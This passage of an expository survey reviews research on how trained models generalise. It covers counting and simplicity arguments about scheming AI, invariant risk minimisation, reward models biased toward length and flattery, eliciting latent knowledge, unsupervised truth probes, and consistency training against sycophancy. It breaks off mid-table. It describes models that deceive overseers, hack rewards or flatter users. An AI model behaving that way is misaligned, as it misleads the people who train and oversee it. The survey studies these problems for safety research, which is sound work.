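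The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that training could well produce models that behave well only so that they can pursue other goals later. One of his arguments is that only a few goals match what the developers intended, but almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well during training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith relies on a looser version of this argument in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He argues that scheming deserves substantial weight because so many goals would lead to it and nobody has a strong reason to think that training avoids them, though he does not assume that all these goals are equally likely. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed models capable of it.

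The second argument is that a preference for simplicity favours schemers. Any long-term goal will do for a schemer, so training can select a simple one, while the intended goal may be complicated. The schemer does not need to store a list of good behaviours because it can work out what its trainers want, though the computation this takes may count against it. Carlsmith also doubts that the saving is large. A model that already understands human concepts can specify the intended goal by pointing to one of them, and picking one concept out of a million takes only about 20 bits.

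Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same kind of counting would show that neural networks cannot generalise. As in the ten-bit example, the functions that fit the training data are evenly split on every unseen input, yet trained networks often do much better than chance. The count leaves out the fact that training favours some of these functions over others. Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network stores its goal in a separate slot that training could fill with almost anything. In their view, a goal is a way of describing patterns of behaviour, which training shapes directly.

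Hubinger answered that the argument should count settings of the weights, or programs, instead of functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues found, by drawing networks at random, that simple functions take up far more of the weight space than complex ones, so this count does not predict that networks fail to generalise. It leaves open whether schemers or sincere models take up more of the space. One can still argue by counting, but the number of possible goals is not enough without an estimate of how much space each one takes up.

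The free-energy formula allows a rough comparison of the two arguments. N equally good scheming solutions are together N times as probable as one, which lowers their free energy by ln N, or about 13.8 for a million solutions. With a million training examples, a difference of 1 in λ also changes the free energy by about 13.8. A million kinds of scheming would therefore only just make up for being slightly more complex than the intended solution. On this account, Belrose and Pope are right that the number of goals is weak evidence, but a small advantage in simplicity could be decisive for either side. The calculation assumes that gradient training behaves like a Bayesian learner, which the bracket experiment only partly supports.

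Elliott and colleagues suggest one way an unwanted strategy could be simpler. An agent trained on many tasks might find that acquiring resources helps in most of them, and a network may represent that one habit more simply than a separate strategy for each task. Their grid experiment does not test this conjecture.

Neither CoinRun nor emergent misalignment is evidence of scheming in particular. The CoinRun agent had no knowledge of its training, and the models fine-tuned on bad advice gave the kind of answers that training had rewarded. To test the simplicity argument directly, researchers would need to estimate λ for a scheming model and a sincere one that behave identically in training. One obstacle is obtaining two such models whose goals are known.

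## Invariance across training environments as a way to exclude spurious features

A spurious feature predicts the label in training but not in use, much as the right-hand end of the level predicted reward in CoinRun. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a network can tell the animals apart by the landscape and then fail on a cow at the beach. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers lose a way to detect such features when they shuffle all their data together. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows varies across countries, while the link between a cow's shape and its label stays the same.

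In this method, a person divides the training data into environments, such as countries or hospitals, and a single predictor must be the best possible in every one. This should exclude any feature whose relation to the label varies, because the best way to use that feature would differ between environments. The designer supplies only the division, and training has to find what stays constant, whereas a designer who builds rotation invariance into a network has to know the symmetry beforehand.

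### The objective and the practical penalty

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training data, and this literature calls it empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ as the average error in environment e, the objective is to minimise

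Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e.

This is a hard constraint, but checking it for a single Φ means solving a separate training problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical version, IRMv1, which minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The derivative is zero in an environment if scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the error there. IRMv1 replaces the constraint with a soft bias of strength λ, and it checks only whether rescaling would help, not whether some other classifier would do better. The 2021 paper *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that this gap can make IRMv1 miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and do worse than ordinary training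 in new environments.

An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how the penalty is meant to work. The target y equals x₁ plus noise, where x₁ and the noise both have variance σ². A second input, x₂, equals y plus noise of variance 1. One environment has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. Within either environment x₂ is by far the better predictor, but the best multiplier for it is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. For x₁ alone the best multiplier is 1 in both. For a combined predictor ax₁ + bx₂, setting the derivative to zero gives

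σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

This can hold for both values of σ² only if the bracket and b² are both zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The penalty leaves two predictors, y = x₁ and the constant 0, and the error term is smaller for the first. With a single environment, a curve of solutions would remain, most of which use x₂.

### Colored MNIST

The standard test of the method is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped each label with probability 25%. They coloured each digit according to the resulting label, red for 1 and green for 0, then swapped the colour with probability 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

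Shape therefore predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment. Colour predicts it with 80% accuracy in one training environment and 90% in the other. Because colour's average of 85% is higher, a learner that only minimises training error should follow colour whenever the two disagree. In the test environment, that rule is right only 10% of the time. The method can detect that colour is unreliable because a red digit has label 1 with a probability of about 80% in one training environment and 90% in the other, so no single predicted probability is right for both.

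| Training method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

The training accuracy of 87.4% is above the 85% possible from colour alone, probably because the network also memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than this network's, but its test accuracy was about 50 points higher. IRM still did worse than the network trained without colour, so removing colour is the better option when it is already known to be irrelevant.

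The result also takes careful tuning. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction, came close to the published accuracies after many attempts but found training unstable across random seeds. If the penalty was too strong, the network gave the same output for every image and stayed at 50% accuracy. This constant solution, which also appeared in the regression example, satisfies the penalty perfectly.

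### How many environments the method needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that two environments are usually far too few. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the averages of the others change with the environment. If the observed data is a linear mixture of these features, the best solution to the IRM objective is the intended predictor only if there are more environments than varying features. Collecting more examples from the same environments does not help, because the result already assumes unlimited data from each.

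Several features that vary across environments can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose there are two such features, each with variance 1. For examples labelled +1, their averages are 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second, and the signs reverse for examples labelled −1. Neither feature is stable alone, but their sum averages 4 for +1 examples in both environments, so the same classifier is best in both. Using the sum also lowers the training error, so a predictor that includes it scores better on the objective. In a new environment where the averages for +1 examples are −3 and −1, the sum predicts the wrong label.

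A third training environment, where the features average 2 and 0, would rule out the sum, because the sum averages only 2 there. No other weighted combination has the same average in all three environments. In general, each environment adds one equation, and each varying feature adds one weight that can be adjusted to satisfy the equations. A photograph may have thousands of varying features, but few data sets come from thousands of environments.

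For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the intended one on inputs close to the training environments and like an ordinarily trained one on all others. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of varying features grows, so training has almost no basis for favoring the intended predictor over it. The constructed predictor gets nearly every answer wrong when the spurious correlations reverse in a sufficiently different environment.

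Arjovsky and colleagues had already called their theorem pessimistic because it required the number of environments to grow with the size of the representation, and they reported that two were often enough in practice. Colored MNIST is a favourable case, with two environments and only one varying feature. The non-linear result also shows only that a bad solution exists, and training might not find it. But avoiding it would depend on some further bias of the network, and the simplicity bias that helps elsewhere may favour a large green area over the shape of a cow. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments cover nearly all the cases the predictor will be used on, ordinary training should do just as well.

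### The DomainBed comparison

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) tested whether such methods help in practice. Both researchers had co-written the IRM paper. Their test suite, DomainBed, compares ordinary training with thirteen specialised methods on seven image datasets. In each run they hid one environment, such as cartoons or sketches, and trained on the rest, training 58,000 models in total. They concluded that no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

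Every method has settings to choose, such as λ, and the choice matters because nobody has data from the test environment in real use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing:

| Data used to choose the settings | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven sets, ordinary | All seven sets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training environments | 51.5% | 52.0% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
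| Each training environment held out in turn | 36.7% | 40.3% | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Examples from the test environment | 57.8% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 66.9% |

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three experiments, each with a different environment hidden during training, so they are not comparable with the original 66.9%. IRM has a clear advantage on Colored MNIST only if the researcher tunes it on the test environment. Researchers usually choose the settings that score best on held-back examples from the training environments. On such examples from the original two training environments, a colour-based network scores about 85% and a shape-based one at most 75%, so this procedure favours the reliance on colour that IRM was meant to prevent.

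The researchers' own results include an exception to the one-point claim. When they held out each training environment in turn, CORAL, a method that matches the averages and correlations of features across environments, scored 65.0%, 1.8 points above ordinary training. They report that no improvement was statistically significant.

On the other data sets there was probably little for IRM to correct. In the 2020 version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that only in Colored MNIST does the environment affect which label an image should get. A sketch and a photograph of a dog look different, for example, but should get the same label. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ordinary training to do well on such tasks, because people assign the labels by looking at the pictures, in much the same way everywhere. They saw more scope for invariance when the label comes from something other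 than the picture, as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

Ordinary training had also improved, and replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised its average by almost four points, more than any specialised method added. Many of the specialised methods can become nearly identical to ordinary training if tuning sets their penalties near zero. *Finding Lost Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes the methods' erratic results to how strongly each one limits the complexity of what the network learns, regardless of the invariance it was designed to enforce.

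Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that their negative result holds only for the settings they tested. They also doubt that the data sets are realistic, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would just label a few cartoons. Even so, *Moment Alignment* (2025) still describes ordinary training as the standard baseline.

### Reward models that ignore length and flattery

Most of these methods were designed to classify images or tables (Cheng et al., 2026, *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*), but recent work applies the same idea to language models. Much of it concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model r learns from pairs of answers, one that people chose and one they rejected, by minimising −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. If people favour longer or more flattering answers, the reward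 model passes that preference on to the chatbot.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) aims for counterfactual invariance. Let T(z) be a prompt and answer as they would have been if an irrelevant property, such as length, had taken the value z. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant if r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′. Training on this definition directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length, and it is hard to cut a 100-word answer to 50 words without changing anything else.

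They enforce a weaker condition instead, that scores be statistically independent of length. They sort the answers into bins by length and add to the training loss

λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′),

summed over all pairs of bins. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. The bins do the work of environments, but the requirement differs from IRM's. IRM asks that a given feature value mean the same in every environment, whereas this penalty asks that the scores themselves be distributed alike.

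This requirement can be too strict if length and quality are related. Suppose 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones are good, and a reward model gives good answers 1 and bad ones 0. Padding an answer doesn't change its score, so the model is already counterfactually invariant to length. But its average score is 0.7 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones, and the penalty pushes these averages together, which makes some scores wrong. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that applies the penalty to chosen and rejected answers separately. If every pair contains one good and one bad answer and people always choose the good one, this version leaves the correct scores unchanged.

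Wang and colleagues tested for flattery with a setup much like Colored MNIST. Each prompt asks a question and adds that the user thinks a given answer is right but isn't sure. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opens the chosen answer with probability 80% and the rejected one with probability 20%, so it predicts the choice without being the reason for it. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and mixed these 1,727 examples with a larger collection of human preferences. They report that their penalty reduced this bias, along with length bias and two other kinds. However, the user's suggestion is always correct in this template, so the training examples test reliance on a phrase more than willingness to endorse a falsehood.

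This approach requires someone to name each irrelevant property. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid that, since nobody can foresee every property that a chatbot might exploit. Their network, CausalRM, splits its internal description of an answer into two parts:

- The "causal" part alone determines the reward. A penalty limits how much information it carries.
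- The "non-causal" part should hold everything else. A second scorer tries to predict people's choices from it, and training adjusts the network to make that scorer fail.

A decoder must also be able to rebuild the original description from both parts, which stops the network from discarding information altogether. Yang and colleagues tested the design on mathematics and dialogue with 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They report more accurate reward models, better chatbots after training, and less sensitivity to length and flattery than with earlier methods.

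It is unclear why this design should remove a strong spurious feature. If people reliably choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the loss rewards keeping it in the causal part, while the second scorer pushes the network to remove it from the other part. The limit on information removes features that predict little for the amount of information they use, which may be enough when length is a weak cue. On pooled Colored MNIST data, the same objective would favour colour, which is simpler than shape and predicts the label better.

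### What the person has to know

Whoever divides the data must already know that the environments differ only in ways that should not affect the prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that a random split makes the environments all alike, while a split on an arbitrary variable can destroy the relation the method is supposed to find.

Colored MNIST can illustrate the second danger. Suppose the flipped labels came from human error, and the pooled images are divided by annotator instead of by colour scheme. Careful annotators mislabel 10% of the digits and careless ones mislabel 40%, which keeps the overall rate at 25%. Shape predicts the label with 90% accuracy in one environment and 60% in the other. Colour depends only on the final label, so its accuracy is 85% in both. A method that worked perfectly would therefore use colour instead of shape.

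*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* includes experiments with this reversed setup, where colour is the stable feature, and IRMv1 often failed to find even that. The method also cannot exclude a spurious feature that is equally reliable in every environment, such as moving right in CoinRun's original levels.

With reward models, a person decides which property is spurious by naming it. Wang and colleagues say their method learns "true" causes, but explain in a footnote that this means whatever the user believes to be true. Some properties are easy to judge and to change. For example, anyone can delete an opening compliment from a response and compare the scores. Researchers train language models to ignore cues in prompts in a similar way. Length is harder because users sometimes ask for a particular length. If a user asks for a one-sentence summary, a reward model that ignores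 length will score a full page too highly.

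## Truth probes that rely on logical consistency

Sometimes nobody can label the right answers or name the spurious feature. A language model may contain information that people cannot check, and training it on human answers could teach it to repeat human mistakes. Some researchers have tried to use logic instead of labels. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so they look inside the model for a quantity that satisfies this rule, hoping it represents the truth, but a great many other quantities also satisfy the rule.

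### Two reporters that fit the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem using an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences would let a thief put a fake picture in front of the camera and take the diamond. The video would look fine, but to forecast it correctly, the predictor must represent the fake picture somewhere in its calculations.

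The developers therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". They can label answers only for simple scenes in which people are sure what happened. Two reporters fit all of these labels. The direct translator converts the predictor's description of the scene into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two disagree when the video would fool a person, in which case the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If the labels contain human errors, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does.

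In CoinRun, a few levels with the coin in a different place were enough to correct the agent's goal. Here the developers cannot add scenes that would distinguish the two reporters, because people would mislabel them.

### Penalties and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make training prefer the direct translator. They rejected any penalty if they could describe one plausible situation where it fails, so their counterexamples do not show that the rejected penalties would usually fail.

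They first considered penalising complexity. This could favour the translator, which only needs to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world. But the translator grows with the predictor, and the simulator does not. If the predictor describes a room as atoms, even answering "how many people are here?" requires a long definition of a person. With a large enough predictor, the simulator is simpler, so the penalty favours it instead.

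A penalty on computing time relies on a similar difference. The simulator has to reason through the human model for every question, while the translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. But in a very large predictor, looking up one answer may involve a huge number of internal quantities, while the human reasoning needed for the training scenes may be easy, so the penalty could favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive than the first, because well-chosen training questions might make the simulator's reasoning take longer than the translator's lookups.

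They also considered penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator needs the finished video. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera perfectly and only later decides whether to steal. From then on, people will certainly believe that the diamond is safe, although the thief may still take it. A reporter will therefore answer sooner than the translator if it says "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is.

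The last penalty is for inconsistency between scenes. Suppose the same tampering is visible in one scene and hidden in another that is otherwise nearly identical. A human simulator reports it only in the first, and people might notice the mismatch. But a different bad reporter could give whatever answers pass the checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They are less sure that it would take little compute, and they call their argument far from conclusive.

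The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up on proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), discusses rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It uses them to pick a situation that a person would consider possible after watching the video, and answers as if that situation were real.

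### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried logical consistency on real language models. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), fits a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text). It works as follows:

1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
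2. Run the language model on both statements and record its activations at the last token, φ⁺ for "Yes" and φ⁻ for "No".
3. Subtract the average of all the φ⁺ from each φ⁺, and the average of all the φ⁻ from each φ⁻. This normalisation removes the most obvious difference between the two statements, which is their last word.
4. Fit weights θ and a constant b so that p = σ(θ·φ + b) behaves like the probability that a statement is true. The logistic function σ keeps p between 0 and 1.

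Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities of the two statements, the loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could make this term zero by giving every statement a probability of 1/2, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller probability towards zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The probe answers yes if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 1/2.

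Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, common-sense questions and questions about a passage. Its average accuracy across five models was 71.2%. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made half of them "yes". Logistic regression trained on the same activations with the correct labels reached 83.7%. The averages leave out a sixth model, which had been trained on most of the datasets.

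"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that a probe can find information missing from a model's answers. It is weaker evidence about deliberate falsehoods, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the false answers in it.

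The method still uses labels for one step. The loss does not specify which of the probe's two groups of answers is the true one, so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test data. A reported accuracy therefore cannot be below 50%. They also describe a way to choose without labels in principle, using statements joined with "and".

### Any yes/no property has a perfect probe

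Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any yes/no property of the questions, some probe has the lowest possible loss and reports that property. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest. It could be whether the question contains an even number of letters. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

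- The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0.
- The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.
- The probe's prediction is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

Both losses are squares, so neither can be lower than zero. They connect the two statements in a pair but not one question to another. With 1,000 questions, each of the 2^1000 possible sets of answers therefore has a probe with zero loss, but only one set is entirely correct.

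A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ changes a probe's answer to any question. The quantity inside the consistency loss only changes sign, so its square stays the same. The original confidence loss can change, because it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 differently, so Farquhar and colleagues corrected it to treat them alike. With this correction, any probe can be turned into one with the same loss and any other set of answers.

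These theorems show that such probes exist as functions, but not that training will find them. A CCS probe is also restricted to a weighted sum of activations, which may be unable to compute whether a question has an even number of letters. This restriction excludes little when the training set is small. If there are fewer than half as many questions as activations, a weighted sum can typically produce any set of training answers that includes both yes and no. Burns and colleagues found that CCS often did well with only a few pairs. In those cases, logical consistency and the restriction to weighted sums can't have been enough to pick out the true answers, so some further bias must have favoured them.

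### Inserted words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what that bias favours by using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each review appeared in a pair of statements, one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". They then added the word "Banana" to the end of both statements in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" in the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy, but others that differed only in their random starting weights did not.

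In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may have detected only which of the words "positive" and "negative" appears twice in the prompt, since that would give the same results. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

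A third prompt gave examples in which Alice answered wrongly whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It did not state her answer to the question being tested. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods remained accurate. This result is less certain than the others because a later group could not reproduce it on three other models.

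Principal component analysis (PCA), one of the simpler methods, takes the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. It has no consistency loss, yet Burns and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 70.1% for it, close to the 71.2% for CCS. In Farquhar and colleagues' later experiments, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

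CCS's success therefore seems to come mostly from the pairing, the normalisation and the salience of truth (how strongly the activations vary with it). This partly defends the method, since truth was often salient in the original datasets, but it undermines the claim that logical consistency identifies the truth.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show why CCS and PCA behave alike. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two normalised activations along some direction. Both average zero over the dataset, so

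Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY).

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which makes a probe confident. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y tend to have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. A high-variance direction, the kind PCA finds, therefore tends to have a low CCS loss.

They then changed the normalisation to remove distractions such as Alice's opinion. Suppose the model represents whether a statement's ending matches her opinion. Across the whole dataset, statements ending in "positive" match half the time, so subtracting their average doesn't remove this feature. But among reviews that Alice calls positive, statements ending in "positive" always match and those ending in "negative" never do, so subtracting each ending's average within this group removes the feature.

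Cluster normalisation finds such groups without labels. It averages the two activations in each pair, which should cancel the differences between the two statements, including which one is true. It then clusters these averages and normalises each cluster separately. Laurito and colleagues tested this on film reviews using Mistral-7B, a smaller model than Chinchilla. They again used logistic regression as the supervised comparison.

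| Added text | CCS | CCS, clustered | PCA | PCA, clustered | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The improvement is large in three of the four comparisons. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion generally interfered with the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

The method could fail if the distraction is related to the truth. If Alice were always right, every review in her "positive" cluster would be positive, and subtracting the cluster averages would remove the truth along with her opinion.

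Clustering also does not separate what a model represents as true from what it represents as some character's belief. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, PCA was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 79% of the time with a prompt that introduced a careful professor. Clustering changed neither figure. A supervised probe reached 81% with both prompts, so the information was available even with the plain one. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist under stricter consistency rules, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people also helps a model predict text from the internet.

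### Internal coherence maximisation

More recent methods connect the questions to one another, which the CCS loss does not do. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for labels y for a whole dataset of examples x that maximise

α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

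P is the probability that a pretrained language model assigns to an example's label when the prompt contains the other labelled examples. The sum is high if the labels follow a single pattern that the model can infer, and α sets the sum's weight in the score. The search starts from about eight randomly labelled examples. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the most likely label and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

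The logical rules do little to determine which labelling a truth probe learns. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with proposed solutions, the rule is that two different answers to a problem cannot both be correct. This allows three of the four ways to label such a pair, or about 5 × 10^47 ways to label 100 separate pairs. Labelling every solution wrong always satisfies the rule. The pretrained model mainly determines which of the allowed labellings the probe learns.

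That choice was often good. Models fine-tuned on ICM's labels matched models trained on correct labels on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They outperformed models trained on crowd workers' labels at judging which of two chatbot answers was better. ICM was also 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

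They also built a task on which ICM should fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that contained the word "sun", but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the word "sun".

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers, so the most coherent answers have the shortest description given the pretrained model. Its main theorem is that improving coherence works if the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well. This condition resembles the one in the guarantees for simplicity bias, and it is hard to check for questions that people cannot answer.

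### Tests with more salient features

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual benchmarks make these methods look too reliable. In these benchmarks, truth is often the most salient feature, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and tested CCS, PCA and other methods on Llama 3.1 models.

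They did not test ICM itself. The closest method they tested was bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels some examples and then uses those labels in its prompt for the next round. Earlier work had found that bootstrapped prompting produced labels about as accurate as ICM's and took much less compute. They also did not test fine-tuning or written reasoning, so the results may not apply to ICM as Wen and colleagues used it.

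One dataset contained statements from a fact-checking site, labelled independently for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers followed political leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, the answers still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy, except those from combinations of many PCA probes.

On GSM8K, adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's agreement is the most salient of these features. They infer this from the size of the effects, so a separate measure of salience would strengthen the explanation.

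Unbalanced training data had a less predictable effect. If every training solution is correct, every "Yes" statement is true, so subtracting the average should remove the information about truth along with the word "Yes". CCS and PCA did get worse in that case, but they did as well as with balanced data or better when every solution was wrong, although the same reasoning applies. On a mixture of mathematics and political value judgements, the unsupervised methods were about as confident about the value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as about the mathematics.

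In the most practical test, methods had to recognise malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sequences that were 99% or 100% safe. The score was the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. No method that used this training data scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled number comparisons, such as whether one number is larger than another, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Training on easy labelled questions was also the first strategy that Christiano and colleagues considered for their reporter. The higher score is encouraging, but the researchers could calculate it only because they already knew which sequences were malicious.

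## Training language models to ignore irrelevant cues

In the tests of truth probes, Alice's opinion of a film review could make the probes respond to her opinion instead of the review itself. Stated opinions also sway language models' answers. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to a wrong option if the user adds "I think it's B, but I'm not sure".

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat this sycophancy as a failure of invariance. The user's guess is a cue that doesn't change which option is right, so the model should give the same answer with and without it. Consistency training is meant to teach this invariance through a kind of data augmentation. It pairs each question with a copy that contains the cue and trains the model to treat the two alike.

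The label is the model's own response to the plain question, so nobody has to know the right answer. But a person must decide beforehand which cues are irrelevant, as with methods that divide data into environments.

### Matching outputs or activations

The simpler version works on outputs. Chua and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as bias-augmented consistency training:

1. Give the model a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4", and record its response.
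2. Add a cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the question with the cue.

Irpan and colleagues added a version that works on the model's activations. Write h(l, t) for the activations at layer l and token t on the prompt with the cue, and h₀(l, t) for those of the original model on the plain prompt. Training minimises the average of

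‖h(l, t) − h₀(l, t)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. If the cue comes first, these tokens cover the whole question. If the cue comes last, hardly any remain.

Before training, the researchers tested whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on prompts that suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with those from the same prompts without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. When they overwrote only one layer, the rate was 65%.

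The 86% figure is probably near the maximum. This model gets 39% of the plain questions wrong. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested option 13% of the time even if the suggestion had no effect, so perfect invariance would give about 87%.

### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on questions in which the user favours a wrong answer, then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, with and without wrong suggestions.

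| Model | Suggestion avoided: before | Output training | Activation training | MMLU accuracy: before | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
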